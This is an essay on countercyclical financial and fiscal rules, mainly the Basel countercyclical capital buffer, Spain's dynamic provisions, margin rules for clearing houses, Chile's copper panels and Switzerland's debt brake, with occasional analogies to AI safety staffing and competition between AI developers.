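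The evidence on shortages of money applies to a slump, when a protected fund for safety salaries could help, but it is less relevant to a race between developers. A mine that slows production for training during a boom loses some sales at a high price, but it can still sell the ore later. A developer that slows down may permanently lose customers or the race itself. The effect on AI safety work is therefore likely to be in the same direction as in mining, but it could be much larger.

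Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Rose could count accidents per million departures, and inspectors can count the operators on a shift. AI developers have had some alarming incidents, but they have no agreed definition of an incident and no duty to report most of them publicly. They also have no equivalent of departures or hours worked from which to calculate a rate, and the worst outcomes have never happened. Texas City shows the danger of relying on whatever is easiest to count, which for AI could be how often a model refuses harmful requests.

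A staffing minimum also requires knowing roughly how many people are enough. Nuclear regulators could set a crew size because reactors are fairly alike and the tasks in a control room are well known. No such standard exists for AI safety research. Testing time may be better suited to a fixed minimum, because an inspector can count the days.

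## The countercyclical capital buffer: how it is set and whether it worked

For decades, banks have had to hold a fixed minimum of capital, which inspectors can measure. Capital is the money a bank has from its owners and past profits rather than from borrowing. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more of it can lose more before it can't repay its depositors.

Regulators set banks' minimum capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a safe loan counts for less than a risky one. Many banks that met the minimum still got into trouble in 2008, and then lent less when their customers most needed credit. Regulators' responses included the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB), extra capital that banks must hold in credit booms and that regulators may release in a downturn.

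### Why a fixed minimum can make the cycle worse

When the required ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets is fixed, a bank can lend much more in a boom. Few borrowers default, and profits add to the bank's capital. Loans also look safer, so where risk weights depend on recent experience, each loan requires less capital. If the bank doesn't expand its lending, a rival will probably make the loans instead.

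In a bust, losses reduce banks' capital and push them to cut lending. Suppose a bank has €100 of risk-weighted loans, a capital requirement of 10 percent and exactly €10 of capital. If it loses €2 on bad loans, it has €8 of capital against €98 of loans, or 8.2 percent. To get back to 10 percent, it must either raise about €1.80 from investors who have just watched it lose money or shrink its loans to €80. One bank can cut its lending without much harm to anyone else, but when most banks do so at once, sound companies can't borrow and some of them fail, which causes more losses at the banks.

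The table compares this bank with one that started with an extra €2.50 of capital.

| Capital before the loss | Capital after the loss | Requirement after the loss | Most loans the bank can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10.00 | €8.00 | 10% | €80 |
| €12.50 | €10.50 | 12.5%, because the buffer stays in force | €84 |
| €12.50 | €10.50 | 10%, because the regulator releases the buffer | €105 |

The extra capital protects depositors regardless, but it does little for borrowers unless the regulator lowers the requirement or the bank is willing to fall below it.

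### From a credit boom to a guide rate

The buffer is part of Basel III, a package of reforms from the Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards. The committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives the buffer the main aim of letting banks keep lending through a period of stress that follows excessive credit growth. A higher requirement might also restrain the boom by making credit more expensive, but the committee treats that as a welcome side effect.

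Each country calculates a guide rate in four steps.

1. It divides all the debt of households and non-financial companies by a year's national output (GDP). This gives the credit-to-GDP ratio.
2. It estimates the ratio's long-run trend with a standard statistical filter, using only the figures available at the time. The filter's smoothing parameter is 400,000, compared with the usual 1,600 for ordinary business cycles, so the trend bends very slowly.
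3. It subtracts the trend from the ratio. The result is the credit-to-GDP gap, in percentage points.
4. It converts the gap $g$ into a guide rate $b$, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

$$b = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g \le 2 \\ 2.5 \times \dfrac{g-2}{8} & \text{if } 2 < g < 10 \\ 2.5 & \text{if } g \ge 10 \end{cases}$$

Between the two thresholds, each point of gap raises the rate by about 0.3 percentage points. A gap of 6 points, halfway between the thresholds, gives a rate of 1.25 percent.

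The debt in the first step includes bonds and loans from foreign lenders as well as loans from domestic banks. Banks can suffer in a bust even when it was other lenders who lent too much, and a narrower measure would give banks a reason to move lending off their own books. The measure excludes government debt because it tends to fall in good times and rise in bad ones, which would make swings in private debt harder to see.

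The thresholds are the same everywhere, so credit has to rise proportionally further above trend in countries where the trend is lower. If a country's trend is 50 percent of GDP, credit has to run 20 percent above trend before the guide reaches its maximum, compared with 5 percent if the trend is 200 percent of GDP.

The committee chose the gap after testing other indicators against past banking crises.

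| Indicator | How it performed |
|---|---|
| Property and share prices, compared with trend | They rose before crises but fell back well before banks got into trouble, so they would have released the buffer too early |
| Bank profits | Good for the United States and Britain before 2008 and for Spain in the early 1990s, poor otherwise |
| Absence of loan losses | It did not distinguish a mild upswing from a wild one, and would have called for very high buffers too soon |
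| Credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay over safe borrowers | Good before 2008, but they would have ranked the 2001 recession above the banking troubles around 1990 |
| Credit-to-GDP gap | The best of the range, though not reliable in every country or period |

### Discretion, notice and reciprocity

The guide rate is not binding. Each country chooses an authority to set the actual rate, usually the central bank, a supervisor, the finance ministry or a joint committee. This authority must calculate and publish the guide rate, but it can give more weight to other evidence if it explains why. The European Central Bank (ECB) calls this arrangement "guided discretion" (ECB 2019). An authority may also set the rate above 2.5 percent.

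An authority announces an increase in the buffer up to 12 months before it takes effect, so that banks have time to build capital from profits, but a cut takes effect immediately. Because of the notice period, the Basel Committee wants authorities to review the rate at least every quarter. It also recommends that an authority releasing the buffer say how long it expects the release to last, because a bank might otherwise hold on to the capital for fear of having to rebuild it soon.

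A bank that falls short of its buffer faces limits on payouts such as dividends. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* (2026) stresses that these limits do not apply to the bank's operations. After a release, the limits no longer apply to the freed capital, so the bank could in principle pay it straight to shareholders, though a supervisor may forbid this if it looks imprudent.

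Reciprocity addresses the fear of losing business to less restricted rivals, a fear that also discourages AI developers from slowing down alone. The borrower's country sets the rate, wherever the bank has its head office. A bank with 60 percent of its private lending in a country with a 2 percent rate, and 40 percent in a country with a zero rate, must hold an overall buffer of 1.2 percent. If foreign banks could ignore the local rate, they would take customers from domestic banks, and the credit boom would continue with different lenders.

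The foreign bank's home regulator enforces the rate, so each country keeps control of its own banks. The home regulator may set a higher rate than the host country's but not a lower one. Reciprocity is compulsory only up to 2.5 percent, so a country that goes higher must rely on other countries to match its rate voluntarily or accept that its own banks will face a higher requirement than foreign banks.

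### Few countries had a buffer in early 2020

The rules became fully effective in January 2019. Fourteen months later the pandemic shut down much of the world economy, and authorities released the buffer almost everywhere they had one. *Doubling Down* (Jude and Levieuge, 2024) charts 16 countries that had a buffer before March 2020. All except Luxembourg then lowered it, most of them to zero.

In most places there was little to release when the pandemic began. *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), a report by the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board, puts the buffer at 0.3 percent of risk-weighted assets across the EU at the end of 2019, compared with 4 percent for all capital buffers combined. Euro-area regulators freed €140 billion of bank capital in the first weeks of the pandemic, but only €12 billion of it came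 from the countercyclical buffer.

Most of the rest came from relaxing rules that were not designed for the purpose. Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues (2021), in *Bank capital buffers and lending in the euro area during the pandemic*, trace about €120 billion to changes in the requirements for individual banks. Regulators let banks meet part of these requirements with cheaper forms of capital and hold less capital than supervisors' guidance called for. The full package raised large banks' room above their requirements by about 1.3 percentage points, so the countercyclical buffer contributed only about a tenth of a point.

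The United States had no countercyclical buffer to release. In 2016 the Federal Reserve adopted a framework under which it would raise the buffer rate once risks to the financial system were meaningfully above normal, but it kept the rate at zero. In March 2019 its board voted four to one to leave it there. Lael Brainard, who dissented, had argued for building up buffers while banks were profitable.

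Part of the explanation is that the rule was working as written. After 2008, households and companies in many countries spent years paying off debt, so there was no credit boom to respond to. The guide was also not meant to predict shocks like the pandemic. On this view, the mistake was designing the rule to tie protection to one particular cause of trouble.

The gap also has weaknesses as a signal. After a big boom and bust, the slow-moving trend stays high for years, so credit can grow quickly again before the gap turns positive. Denmark's authorities revised their framework in 2017 partly because credit indicators showed risk building up only late in the cycle. Since banks also had a year's notice, the extra capital might arrive after the boom was over. Lithuania moved away from the gap the same year, after its readings differed from those of other credit market indicators.

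A recession can distort the gap in the opposite direction, because GDP is in the denominator. Suppose a country has debts of 150 and GDP of 100, and its ratio is 2 points above trend. If GDP falls by 5 percent while debts and the trend don't change, the ratio rises from 150 to about 158 percent. The gap widens to almost 10 points, and the guide rises from zero to nearly its maximum during a slump. The Basel Committee warned authorities not to follow the guide in such a case, which is one reason it left room for judgement.

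*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts that many criticisms of the gap have merit, particularly those about emerging economies and measurement, but still defends it as a robust single indicator of growing financial vulnerabilities across many countries and crises. The paper also argues that some critics misunderstand the buffer's objective, and that anyone who expects the buffer to steer the business cycle will judge the gap by the wrong test.

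Discretion can lead regulators to put off raising the rate, a problem they call inaction bias. Banks complain as soon as the rate goes up, while the benefit is a milder crisis at some unknown date, quite possibly after the regulators who raised it have left. An ambiguous indicator makes it easy to wait another quarter. Only two countries gave inaction bias as a reason for changing their approach in the survey by the ECB and the European Systemic Risk Board, but the authorities were reporting on themselves and may have understated the problem.

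*From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) finds that European authorities have followed neither the Basel guide nor the indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends. How a country funds its bank supervision is among the main influences on the buffer rate it sets. This counts against the view that authorities use their discretion to apply expert judgement about risk, because an authority can't learn from its funding arrangements whether a boom is under way.

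Döme and Sigmund also calculate that if European authorities had applied the guide mechanically before 2008, banks would have built up enough capital to cover the €240 billion that governments spent on stabilising them. But according to the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024), the Bank of England's analysis of the same period suggests that Britain would have needed a rate of 3.5 to 5 percent in 2007, well above the guide's maximum. Döme and Sigmund test whether the capital would have matched the bailouts, while the Bank of England tests whether banks could have absorbed their losses without severely restricting credit, the outcome the buffer is mainly meant to prevent.

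### What the releases did to lending

The releases of March 2020 gave economists their first good chance to study the buffer in use. Earlier changes had almost all been increases, announced long in advance in calm conditions. The main exception came in 2016, when the Bank of England cut the rate from 0.5 percent to zero after Britain's referendum on EU membership.

Bedayo and Galán (2024), in *The impact of the countercyclical capital buffer on credit*, followed 170 banks in 25 EU countries from late 2013 to the end of 2020, a period that covers both the buffer's build-up and its release. They controlled for differences between banks, economic conditions, and government stimulus and dividend limits during the pandemic. Releasing the buffer supported lending, most of all at banks with the least capital above their requirements, where it added up to 0.65 percentage points to loan growth for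 about three quarters. The data end about three quarters after the release, so the study could not have detected a longer effect.

The earlier build-up had reduced lending by less than the release increased it. Raising the buffer reduced lending only in the short run and only at the banks closest to their minimum capital requirements. The effect faded once these banks had raised capital and restored their usual margin above the requirements, perhaps because investors charge a safer bank less for capital. Banks with plenty of capital did not cut lending at all. Building the buffer therefore did little harm, but increases of the size tried so far also did little to restrain credit.

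Jude and Levieuge studied the interest rates on loans rather than the amount lent. In a sample of 54 countries, they compared those that released a buffer with those that did not. For each percentage point released, rates on loans to companies fell by about 0.11 percentage points more than in countries that did not release a buffer, and by up to 0.21 points more in advanced economies. A reduction of 0.11 points saves the borrower €1,100 a year on a €1 million loan. Mortgage rates moved much less. The researchers call the effect modest.

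The comparison could mislead, because countries that had built a buffer by 2020 probably had stricter supervisors, and possibly healthier banks, than those that had not. Jude and Levieuge ran many placebo tests, which look for the same effect where there should be none, and these did not overturn their result. The size of the effect is also plausible. They report that an earlier study in Britain found that a one-point lower capital requirement on mortgages cut mortgage rates by 10 to 16 basis points.

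Other studies of the pandemic mostly found that releasing the buffer had a positive effect on lending. Bedayo and Galán include among these a study by Dursun-de Neef and colleagues (2023), which compared European banks before and after the releases, with banks in countries that released nothing as the control group. The Basel Committee's 2022 evaluation found more mixed results, according to Jude and Levieuge, though its half-yearly data may have been too coarse to detect a brief effect.

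### Buffers that banks would not use

A bank that makes losses can draw on its buffers without waiting for regulators to release them, provided it accepts the limits on payouts. If banks did this willingly, regulators could set one large, fixed buffer and let each bank decide when to use it.

Couaillier and colleagues tested this with euro-area data from mid-2019 to the end of 2020. They compared the quarter of banks with the least room before the pandemic, less than 3 percentage points above their combined buffers, with the rest. They used loan records to separate a bank's unwillingness to lend from a company's unwillingness to borrow. The banks close to their buffers lent 2.7 percent less to companies than other banks did, and also moved towards safer assets.

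These banks still had capital above their buffers when they cut lending. They treated the top of the buffer as the minimum and kept a margin above it. So in the worked example, a bank in the middle row would probably shrink its loans to €84 or less instead of using the buffer, which was meant to prevent such cuts.

The customers of banks with small margins could not easily borrow elsewhere. Companies that had got more than three quarters of their credit from these banks borrowed 5.3 percent less than companies that relied on banks with larger margins. For companies with only one bank, the fall was 1.7 percentage points greater. The comparison of companies matters because a comparison of banks alone cannot rule out that customers switched banks and total credit stayed the same.

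Banks near their buffers also tended to be less profitable and to have worse loans, which might have made them cautious anyway. As a check on their main results, Couaillier and colleagues matched these banks with similar ones that had more room. Matching can't account for every difference between banks, but Bedayo and Galán cite work by Berrospide and colleagues in which American banks with little room above their requirements also cut lending more than others.

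There are several reasons why a bank might refuse to use a buffer it is free to use:

- Falling into the buffer restricts dividends and bonuses, which shareholders and managers dislike.
- Investors may take it as a sign of weakness and charge the bank more for funds.
- Other rules may bind first. A bank can run into a separate minimum before it has used much of its buffer.

Releasing the buffer removes the first reason and weakens the second, because the regulator lowers the threshold for every bank at once and no single bank stands out. In the ECB data, banks that benefited from the 2020 relief increased their lending to companies by 3.1 percent relative to other banks and charged them interest rates 7 basis points lower. The effect was stronger at banks whose capital was close to their buffer requirements, and small and medium-sized companies gained most. But these figures cover the whole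 relief package, and the countercyclical buffer was less than a tenth of it, so they are better evidence for lowering capital requirements in a crisis than for releasing this buffer in particular.

### What else kept credit flowing

The euro area avoided a credit crunch in 2020. Lending to companies rose by about €250 billion from March to May, a record, according to Jude and Levieuge. The buffer was at most a small part of the reason, because governments and central banks intervened on a much larger scale in the same weeks.

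Government loan guarantees probably did more to support lending than releasing buffers did. If a company failed to repay a guaranteed loan, the state covered some or all of the loss. The guaranteed part had a risk weight of zero, so a bank could lend it without more capital, whether or not its regulator had released a buffer. Couaillier and colleagues find that lending would have been lower without the guarantees, especially at banks close to their buffers. For new loans without a guarantee, each additional percentage point of capital above a bank's buffers was associated with 2.6 percent more lending. Capital therefore constrained lending more when the state did not carry the risk.

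Central banks cut interest rates and offered banks cheap long-term funding on condition that they lent it out. These measures and the buffer release seem to have reinforced each other. In countries that released a buffer, each one-percentage-point cut in the central bank's rate lowered corporate lending rates by 18 basis points more than elsewhere. The release also had a larger effect where the central bank's rate was already low. This interaction makes sense, because cheap funding does not help much if a bank lacks the capital to make more loans.

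Most countries also imposed or recommended limits on dividends in 2020, so banks could not simply pass the released capital to their shareholders. A release without such limits might have led to less lending than a release with them, but no country's experience in 2020 provides a clean test of that.

Euro area banks all faced much the same monetary policy, but they differed in their room above capital requirements and in their use of guarantees. The studies can therefore separate the effects of these policies only by comparing banks. This identifies differences in lending between banks reasonably well, but it cannot give a reliable total for the credit that the buffer saved.

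The pandemic was also a fairly easy test of the buffer. The shock was sudden and severe, but government support for households and companies spared banks the loan losses of an ordinary financial bust. No country has yet built up the buffer through a large credit boom and then released it when the boom collapsed, the sequence the Basel Committee had in mind. The evidence from 2020 supports having capital that regulators can release, but it has much less bearing on whether they can recognise a boom in time to build that capital.

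### A buffer for normal times

Many authorities now aim for a positive neutral rate, a CCyB above zero when risks are neither low nor high, rather than waiting for a boom. Britain adopted this approach first, in 2016. Lithuania, Ireland and the Czech Republic followed before the pandemic, and most others did so afterwards. The table shows the target rates the Basel Committee had recorded by November 2024, including some that had yet to take effect and a South African proposal.

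| Neutral rate | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Greece |
| 1% | Australia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Estonia, Hong Kong, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia, South Africa, Spain |
| 1.5% | Ireland |
| 2% | Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, United Kingdom |

Denmark and Norway have no target but start building the buffer early in the upswing. Norway normally keeps its rate in the upper part of the 0 to 2.5 percent range and does not cut it automatically when risks recede.

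The two most common reasons in the European survey were doubt about identifying a dangerous boom reliably and soon enough, and the wish to be sure of acting in time. Seventeen of the 30 countries gave each reason. Fifteen wanted to spread the build-up over more years, and fifteen wanted protection against shocks unrelated to credit, such as pandemics, wars and natural disasters.

With a positive neutral rate, an authority no longer needs to spot the start of a boom to have a buffer it can release later. It only needs to notice that a crisis has begun, which is much easier. In ordinary times the buffer works like a floor, except that the regulator can release it. It becomes countercyclical in the original sense only when the authority raises the rate above neutral. If risk fell gradually, authorities in most European countries would lower the rate to neutral but no further. Before going below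 neutral, they would look for mounting loan losses or a sharp tightening of credit.

Authorities choose the neutral rate in different ways. The Bank of England uses past losses, academic research and stress tests, which estimate how much banks would lose in an imagined recession. The Dutch central bank started from the €12 billion that Dutch banks lost at the worst point between 2007 and 2016. It wanted a buffer large enough for a release to make a difference, and for a partial release to be possible. All authorities rely heavily on judgement, and some simply pick the amount they would like to be able to release.

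Countries also differ on whether the neutral rate raises the peak rate in a boom. In some, it is added to whatever the boom requires, so the peak is higher than under the old approach. In most European countries, the peak stays the same and banks start building towards it sooner. If Britain needed 3.5 to 5 percent in 2007, a neutral rate of 1 percent would have supplied less than a third of that, so regulators still need to raise the rate when a boom arrives.

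The buffer's cost is harder to judge than the small effects of past increases suggest. Jude and Levieuge cite surveys by the Basel Committee in which each extra percentage point of required capital adds 10 to 25 basis points to lending rates. Releasing a point in 2020 lowered rates by about 11 basis points. On interest rates alone, a standing buffer seems not to be worth its cost, because borrowers would pay for it every year and benefit only in a crisis. The case for it depends on how many loans banks would otherwise refuse and how many banks would otherwise fail, and both are hard to count.

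Countries without a neutral rate had other objections. Seven preferred a different tool, usually the EU's systemic risk buffer, which a regulator can use against almost any danger to the financial system that other rules don't cover. Italy introduced one for this purpose. Seven worried that EU law tied the CCyB too closely to credit growth, and eight worried that there was no international framework for the neutral rate. Some countries have found ways around the legal problem. Hong Kong changed its law in 2023 so that a positive rate no longer required excessive credit growth. Spain meets a legal requirement that risks be present by describing the risks that justify its rate as moderate.

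### Adoption and reform in 2025 and 2026

In May 2026 the Philippine central bank also adopted a positive neutral rate, which requires banks to build extra capital even when credit is growing normally, according to the Inquirer's *BSP to finally enforce tighter capital buffer rules on banks* (2026). Most countries in the European survey wanted EU law to give less prominence to the credit-to-GDP gap, which would bring the law closer to what authorities already do.

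In December 2025 the ECB suggested merging the CCyB with the systemic risk buffer into a single releasable buffer, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) recommended the same in June 2026. The merger would end the argument over which of the two buffers should cover shocks from outside the credit cycle. But outsiders could find it harder to tell whether an authority was responding to a boom, because a change in the combined rate might have any of several causes.

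Growth and competition are now a large part of the discussion. In July the European Commission sent the European Parliament and national governments a communication titled *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026). The EU plans a wider reform of banking rules by early 2027, aimed at increasing investment (Euronews, *EU plans banking reform by early 2027 to unlock billions in investment*, 2026). Simpler buffers need not be smaller, but a reform meant to encourage lending gives banks an opening to ask for lower capital requirements, and they will do so in good times, long after the last crisis.

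National authorities are still raising their buffers. The ECB's *Macroprudential measures* (2026) records that Lithuania, which pioneered the neutral rate with a target of 1 percent, announced in July that it would raise its rate to 1.25 percent from August 2027. In September, Croatia announced a rate of 2.25 percent from October 2027, close to the top of the Basel guide's range.

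## Other financial and fiscal rules meant to counter the cycle

A decade before the Basel Committee designed its buffer, Spain required its banks to set aside money in good times according to a formula, so no official had to decide that a boom had begun. Clearing houses and some governments also follow rules meant to counter the cycle. These rules differ in how much they leave to judgement and in who can change them.

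### Spain's provisions against unseen losses

A provision is money that a bank deducts from its profits to cover loans that borrowers may not repay. Banks normally make "specific" provisions, which cover loans that have already gone bad, so provisions are tiny in a boom and jump in a slump. From 2000 the Banco de España, Spain's central bank and bank supervisor, also required "dynamic" provisions against losses that were probably building up but nobody could yet trace to a particular borrower.

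Jesús Saurina and Carlos Trucharte, two of its officials, explain the formula in the Banco de España's *Revista de Estabilidad Financiera* (2017). For a bank with one class of loan, the dynamic provision $D$ for a period is

$$D = \alpha\,\Delta C + \beta C - S,$$

where $C$ is the bank's lending, $\Delta C$ is the change in lending and $S$ is its specific provisions. The first term charges the bank for new loans. The second is the specific provision it would make in an average period of the cycle. Both rates depend on risk, with $\alpha$ running from zero to 2.5 percent and $\beta$ from zero to 1.64 percent.

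The table applies the medium-risk rates, 1.8 and 0.65 percent, to an invented bank with €100 million of loans.

| Conditions | Growth in loans | Specific provisions | Dynamic provisions | Total charge against profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | €20m | €0.05m | €0.96m paid in | €1.01m |
| Average year | None | €0.65m | None | €0.65m |
| Slump | None | €2.00m | €1.35m drawn out | €0.65m |

Specific provisions cancelled out of the total, which was always $\alpha\,\Delta C + \beta C$. In a slump the bank therefore reported the same charge as in an average year, until its fund fell to the regulator's minimum. The fund also had a ceiling, so it could not grow indefinitely in a long boom.

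Herring (2017), in *Countercyclical Provisions, a Partial Answer to Disaster Myopia*, explains that supervisors lose influence in a boom because they struggle to restrain a bank that is very profitable and has few bad loans. With an automatic rule, they don't have to argue for restraint. Spanish bankers still objected to their country's rule, since the provisions took 15 to 20 percent of their net operating income and no foreign regulator asked for anything similar. According to the Banco de España, the same bankers complained after the crisis that the rule should have been much tougher.

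### What the provisions did for lending

*Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect with Spain's register of business loans. The formula affected banks differently because they held different kinds of loans, so the study could compare how several banks changed their lending to the same company. This rules out the company's demand for loans as the reason some banks changed their lending more than others.

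When the rule began, banks that had to set aside more cut their lending more. But in a working paper from the same project, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012) found no lasting fall in companies' total credit three quarters later, because companies borrowed elsewhere. Some of the lending moved to banks that the rule hardly affected or did not cover. A safety rule that covered only some AI developers could shift work to the others in the same way.

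In the crisis, companies could not switch banks so easily. Each extra percentage point of buffer a bank had built up led to 9 percentage points more credit for its business borrowers, whose employment was 6 points higher and chance of survival 1 point higher. Banks with larger buffers also shortened their loans and demanded more collateral, perhaps to offset the risk of lending more.

Two of the four researchers worked for the Banco de España, which had designed the provisions. But their method is strong, and the result is consistent with most of the pandemic studies of the Basel buffer.

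### Why the fund ran out

Spanish banks had saved about €26 billion in the fund when they began to draw on it in 2008. Funcas, a Spanish research foundation, published an estimate that the banks' provisions for losses from 2008 onward came to €290 billion, or 17.1 percent of the credit outstanding when the crisis began. The fund covered about 9 percent of those provisions.

The fund did delay the damage. In the working paper's figures, specific provisions rose tenfold between 2007 and 2009, from about 0.05 to more than 0.5 percent of credit, but total provisions rose only from about 0.15 to 0.35 percent because the fund absorbed the difference. Baudino, Herrera and Restoy (2023), in *The 2008–14 banking crisis in Spain*, calculate that banks that later needed rescuing had €7 billion in the fund, equal to about 15 percent of the support they received.

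The Banco de España had based the rates on the previous credit cycle, which included a much milder recession in 1993. Duarte Neves (2017), in *The Countercyclical Provisions of the Banco de España, 2000-2016*, adds that average losses in that cycle were 0.9 percent and the regulator halved this figure in setting the rule. He grants that the mistake is easy to see in hindsight. Even a fund twice as large would have covered less than a fifth of the eventual provisions.

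A better estimate from the same data would not have solved the problem, because an average based on one cycle is very uncertain, as Herring points out. Spain's boom also differed from the previous one. Lending to builders and property developers grew tenfold after the country joined the euro, and the share of those loans that were bad rose from 0.3 percent in 2006 to 37 percent in 2013. The formula charged banks for new lending but ignored how much riskier a developer's loan had become since the rates were set.

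The provisions also did not restrain the boom, in which credit growth approached 30 percent a year. Baudino and colleagues conclude that such buffers can restrain a boom only if regulators set them very high, and that direct limits on risky lending may work better. Similarly, in Gan's model, a compulsory safety share helps but leaves developers free to race.

### Slovenia's release in 2008

Slovenia's central bank created a similar buffer almost by accident. In 2006 new international accounting standards let banks hold smaller provisions than the central bank's cautious rules had required. To stop banks from paying out the difference as dividends, the central bank made them deduct it from the capital they could count towards their requirements. The deduction averaged 0.8 percent of risk-weighted assets and ranged from almost nothing at some banks to more than 3 percent at others.

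Banks and auditors asked the central bank several times to remove the deduction. The central bank refused until December 2007, and then put the change off until excessive lending slowed. It removed the deduction in the last quarter of 2008, when the first signs of a banking crisis appeared.

*Empirical Evidence on the Effectiveness of Capital Buffer Release* (Sivec and Volk, 2022) used the same kind of comparison as the Spanish study, looking at companies that borrowed from at least two banks. These companies accounted for 84 percent of business lending. For each extra percentage point of buffer a bank had before the release, its lending to a given company grew by 11 percentage points more over the following year. Companies that were behind on their payments did not benefit, so banks were not simply using the capital to keep failing borrowers in business.

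The effect was statistically significant only in the third and fourth quarters after the release, so a buffer may not help immediately. Sivec and Volk found no effect when they repeated the test with a false release date one year earlier, so these banks had probably not been growing faster all along.

The release also led banks to recognise losses sooner. A bank with one more percentage point of buffer raised its provisions for borrowers in arrears by an extra 8 percent or so of the loan's value. But the buffer was small compared with Slovenian banks' losses from 2009 to 2014, which came to 10 percent of their pre-crisis assets.

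### Margin rules for clearing houses

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller and pays one if the other defaults. It collects initial margin, collateral against the loss it might make while closing a defaulter's positions. If the amount required depends on recent price swings, it is low in calm markets and rises abruptly in turbulent ones, when traders most need cash.

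Since 2013, EU rules have required clearing houses to use at least one of three protections. In a hypothetical example, the basic model gives a margin of 100 in calm markets and 200 after price swings double. Data from a past period of stress would give 300, and ten years of prices would give 150.

| Method | Margin in calm markets | Margin after swings double | Extra collateral traders must find |
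|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model alone | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Add a 25% buffer, which the clearing house may use up in stress | 125 | 200 | 75 |
| Give stressed periods a weight of at least 25% | 150 | 225 | 75 |
| Never go below the margin implied by ten years of prices | 150 | 200 | 50 |

Each method works by charging traders more in calm markets. A big enough shock can still cause a large margin call, and none of the methods applies to variation margin, the daily payments traders make when prices move against them.

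In March 2020, initial margin at clearing houses worldwide rose by roughly $300 billion, according to a later review by the Basel Committee and two other international bodies. Variation margin peaked at about $140 billion in one day. The clearing houses came through safely, but their margin calls added to a rush for cash that central banks had to relieve. The total doesn't show how much larger the calls would have been without the EU's protections, because every EU clearing house had to use at least one. Simulations by David Murphy and colleagues at the Bank of England suggest that no single method is best for every market, and that regulators should judge the resulting margin rather than prescribe the method.

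The 2022 energy crisis was a harder test. European gas cost around €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 and briefly more than €300 in August 2022. As prices rose, power companies that had sold their output in advance had to raise enormous sums of cash, even though the electricity they would later deliver had also become more valuable. A 25 percent buffer was too small to cover this. Germany, Sweden and Finland offered energy companies loans or guarantees so they wouldn't run out of cash.

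In November 2022 the European Commission also temporarily widened the collateral that clearing houses could accept, including bank guarantees not themselves backed by collateral. A 2024 law made such guarantees permanently eligible. These changes made margin calls easier to meet without making them smaller, but they also increased reliance on banks' promises during a crisis.

The EU's securities regulator proposed tighter standards for the three protections in 2023. In January 2025 the international bodies made ten proposals, mostly about helping traders anticipate margin calls and about how quickly margin should respond to markets. Both the regulator and the international bodies accept that specifying a buffer in a rule doesn't ensure that it is large enough or that clearing houses use it well.

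### Chile's copper experts

Governments face the same temptation as banks, because rising tax revenue in a boom makes permanent spending look affordable. Chile's government is especially exposed, since much of its revenue depends on the price of copper. From 2001 it therefore planned its spending around a structural balance, the budget balance it would have if the economy were on trend and copper sold at its long-run price.

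If copper sells for $4 a pound and its long-run price is $3, the government must save the revenue from the extra dollar. If the price falls to $2, it may spend as though copper sold for $3 and cover the gap with savings or borrowing.

A finance minister who wanted to spend more could forecast a higher long-run copper price, so Chile asks outside experts. Each member of one panel estimates the average price over the next ten years, and the ministry drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. Another panel supplies the figures for estimating the economy's trend.

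The panel's copper price estimate tripled during the boom, from 99 cents for the 2006 budget to $3.02 for 2012. The experts were roughly right, since copper averaged about $3 over the next ten years. The increase therefore need not reflect what Herring calls disaster myopia, in which people gradually stop believing in a danger they haven't seen for a while.

The Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel found in a 2011 study of 33 countries that official budget forecasts were too optimistic on average, especially in booms. The bias was worse in European countries subject to the EU's deficit limit, where an optimistic forecast helps a government appear to comply. Frankel credits Chile's panels with avoiding this bias.

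But the president chooses the target, not the panels. A 2006 law requires each new president to announce a fiscal policy and its effect on the structural balance, but doesn't specify a number. The government lowered its target from a surplus of 1 percent of GDP to 0.5 percent for 2008, while copper was still expensive, and to zero in 2009. Later presidents aimed for deficits of various sizes and often revised those targets too. In 2024 the structural deficit was more than 3 percent of GDP, compared with a target of 1.9 percent.

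Even so, the rule helped Chile in the recession of 2009. The government had resisted strong pressure to spend its copper income, and its stabilisation fund held about $20 billion at the end of 2008. Chile spent about $9 billion of that in 2009.

### Switzerland's debt brake

Switzerland's voters put a debt brake into the constitution in 2001, with 85 percent in favour, and it took effect in 2003. The law that applies it limits ordinary federal spending $G$ to

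$$G = R \times \frac{Y^*}{Y},$$

where $R$ is revenue, $Y$ is the country's output and $Y^*$ is its trend. With revenue of 80 billion francs and output 2 percent below trend, the government may spend about 81.6 billion. With output 2 percent above trend, it may spend only 78.4 billion.

Parliament can approve extraordinary spending in an emergency, but only by a majority of all members in each chamber, not just of those voting. The government records any overspending in special accounts and must make up for it in later years.

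Parliament eased the brake almost at once because the budget already had a large structural deficit in 2003, and gave the government until 2007 to remove it. During the pandemic, Parliament used the emergency clause for tens of billions of francs of spending. The law normally requires the government to make up for such spending within six years, but in 2022 Parliament extended the deadline to 2035.

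Parliament did not abolish the limit on ordinary spending in either case. Federal debt fell from about 124 billion francs in 2003 to 97 billion in 2019. In 2024 the upper chamber rejected a plan to pay for the army and aid to Ukraine through a 15-billion-franc fund outside the brake. Switzerland is rich and had unusually low debt to begin with, so we can't conclude from its record that the same rule would hold elsewhere.

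### Formula or discretion

The table compares what each rule made automatic with what people later changed.

| Rule | Automatic part | Main changes | Who made them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's dynamic provisions | Saving and drawing down | Four revisions, including a modest loosening in 2005 and a lower minimum for the fund in 2008 | Banco de España |
| Slovenia's deduction | Its size at each bank | Removal in late 2008 | Central bank |
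| EU margin rules | A minimum protection, of a type the clearing house chooses | Wider range of collateral from 2022 | European Commission, then EU legislators |
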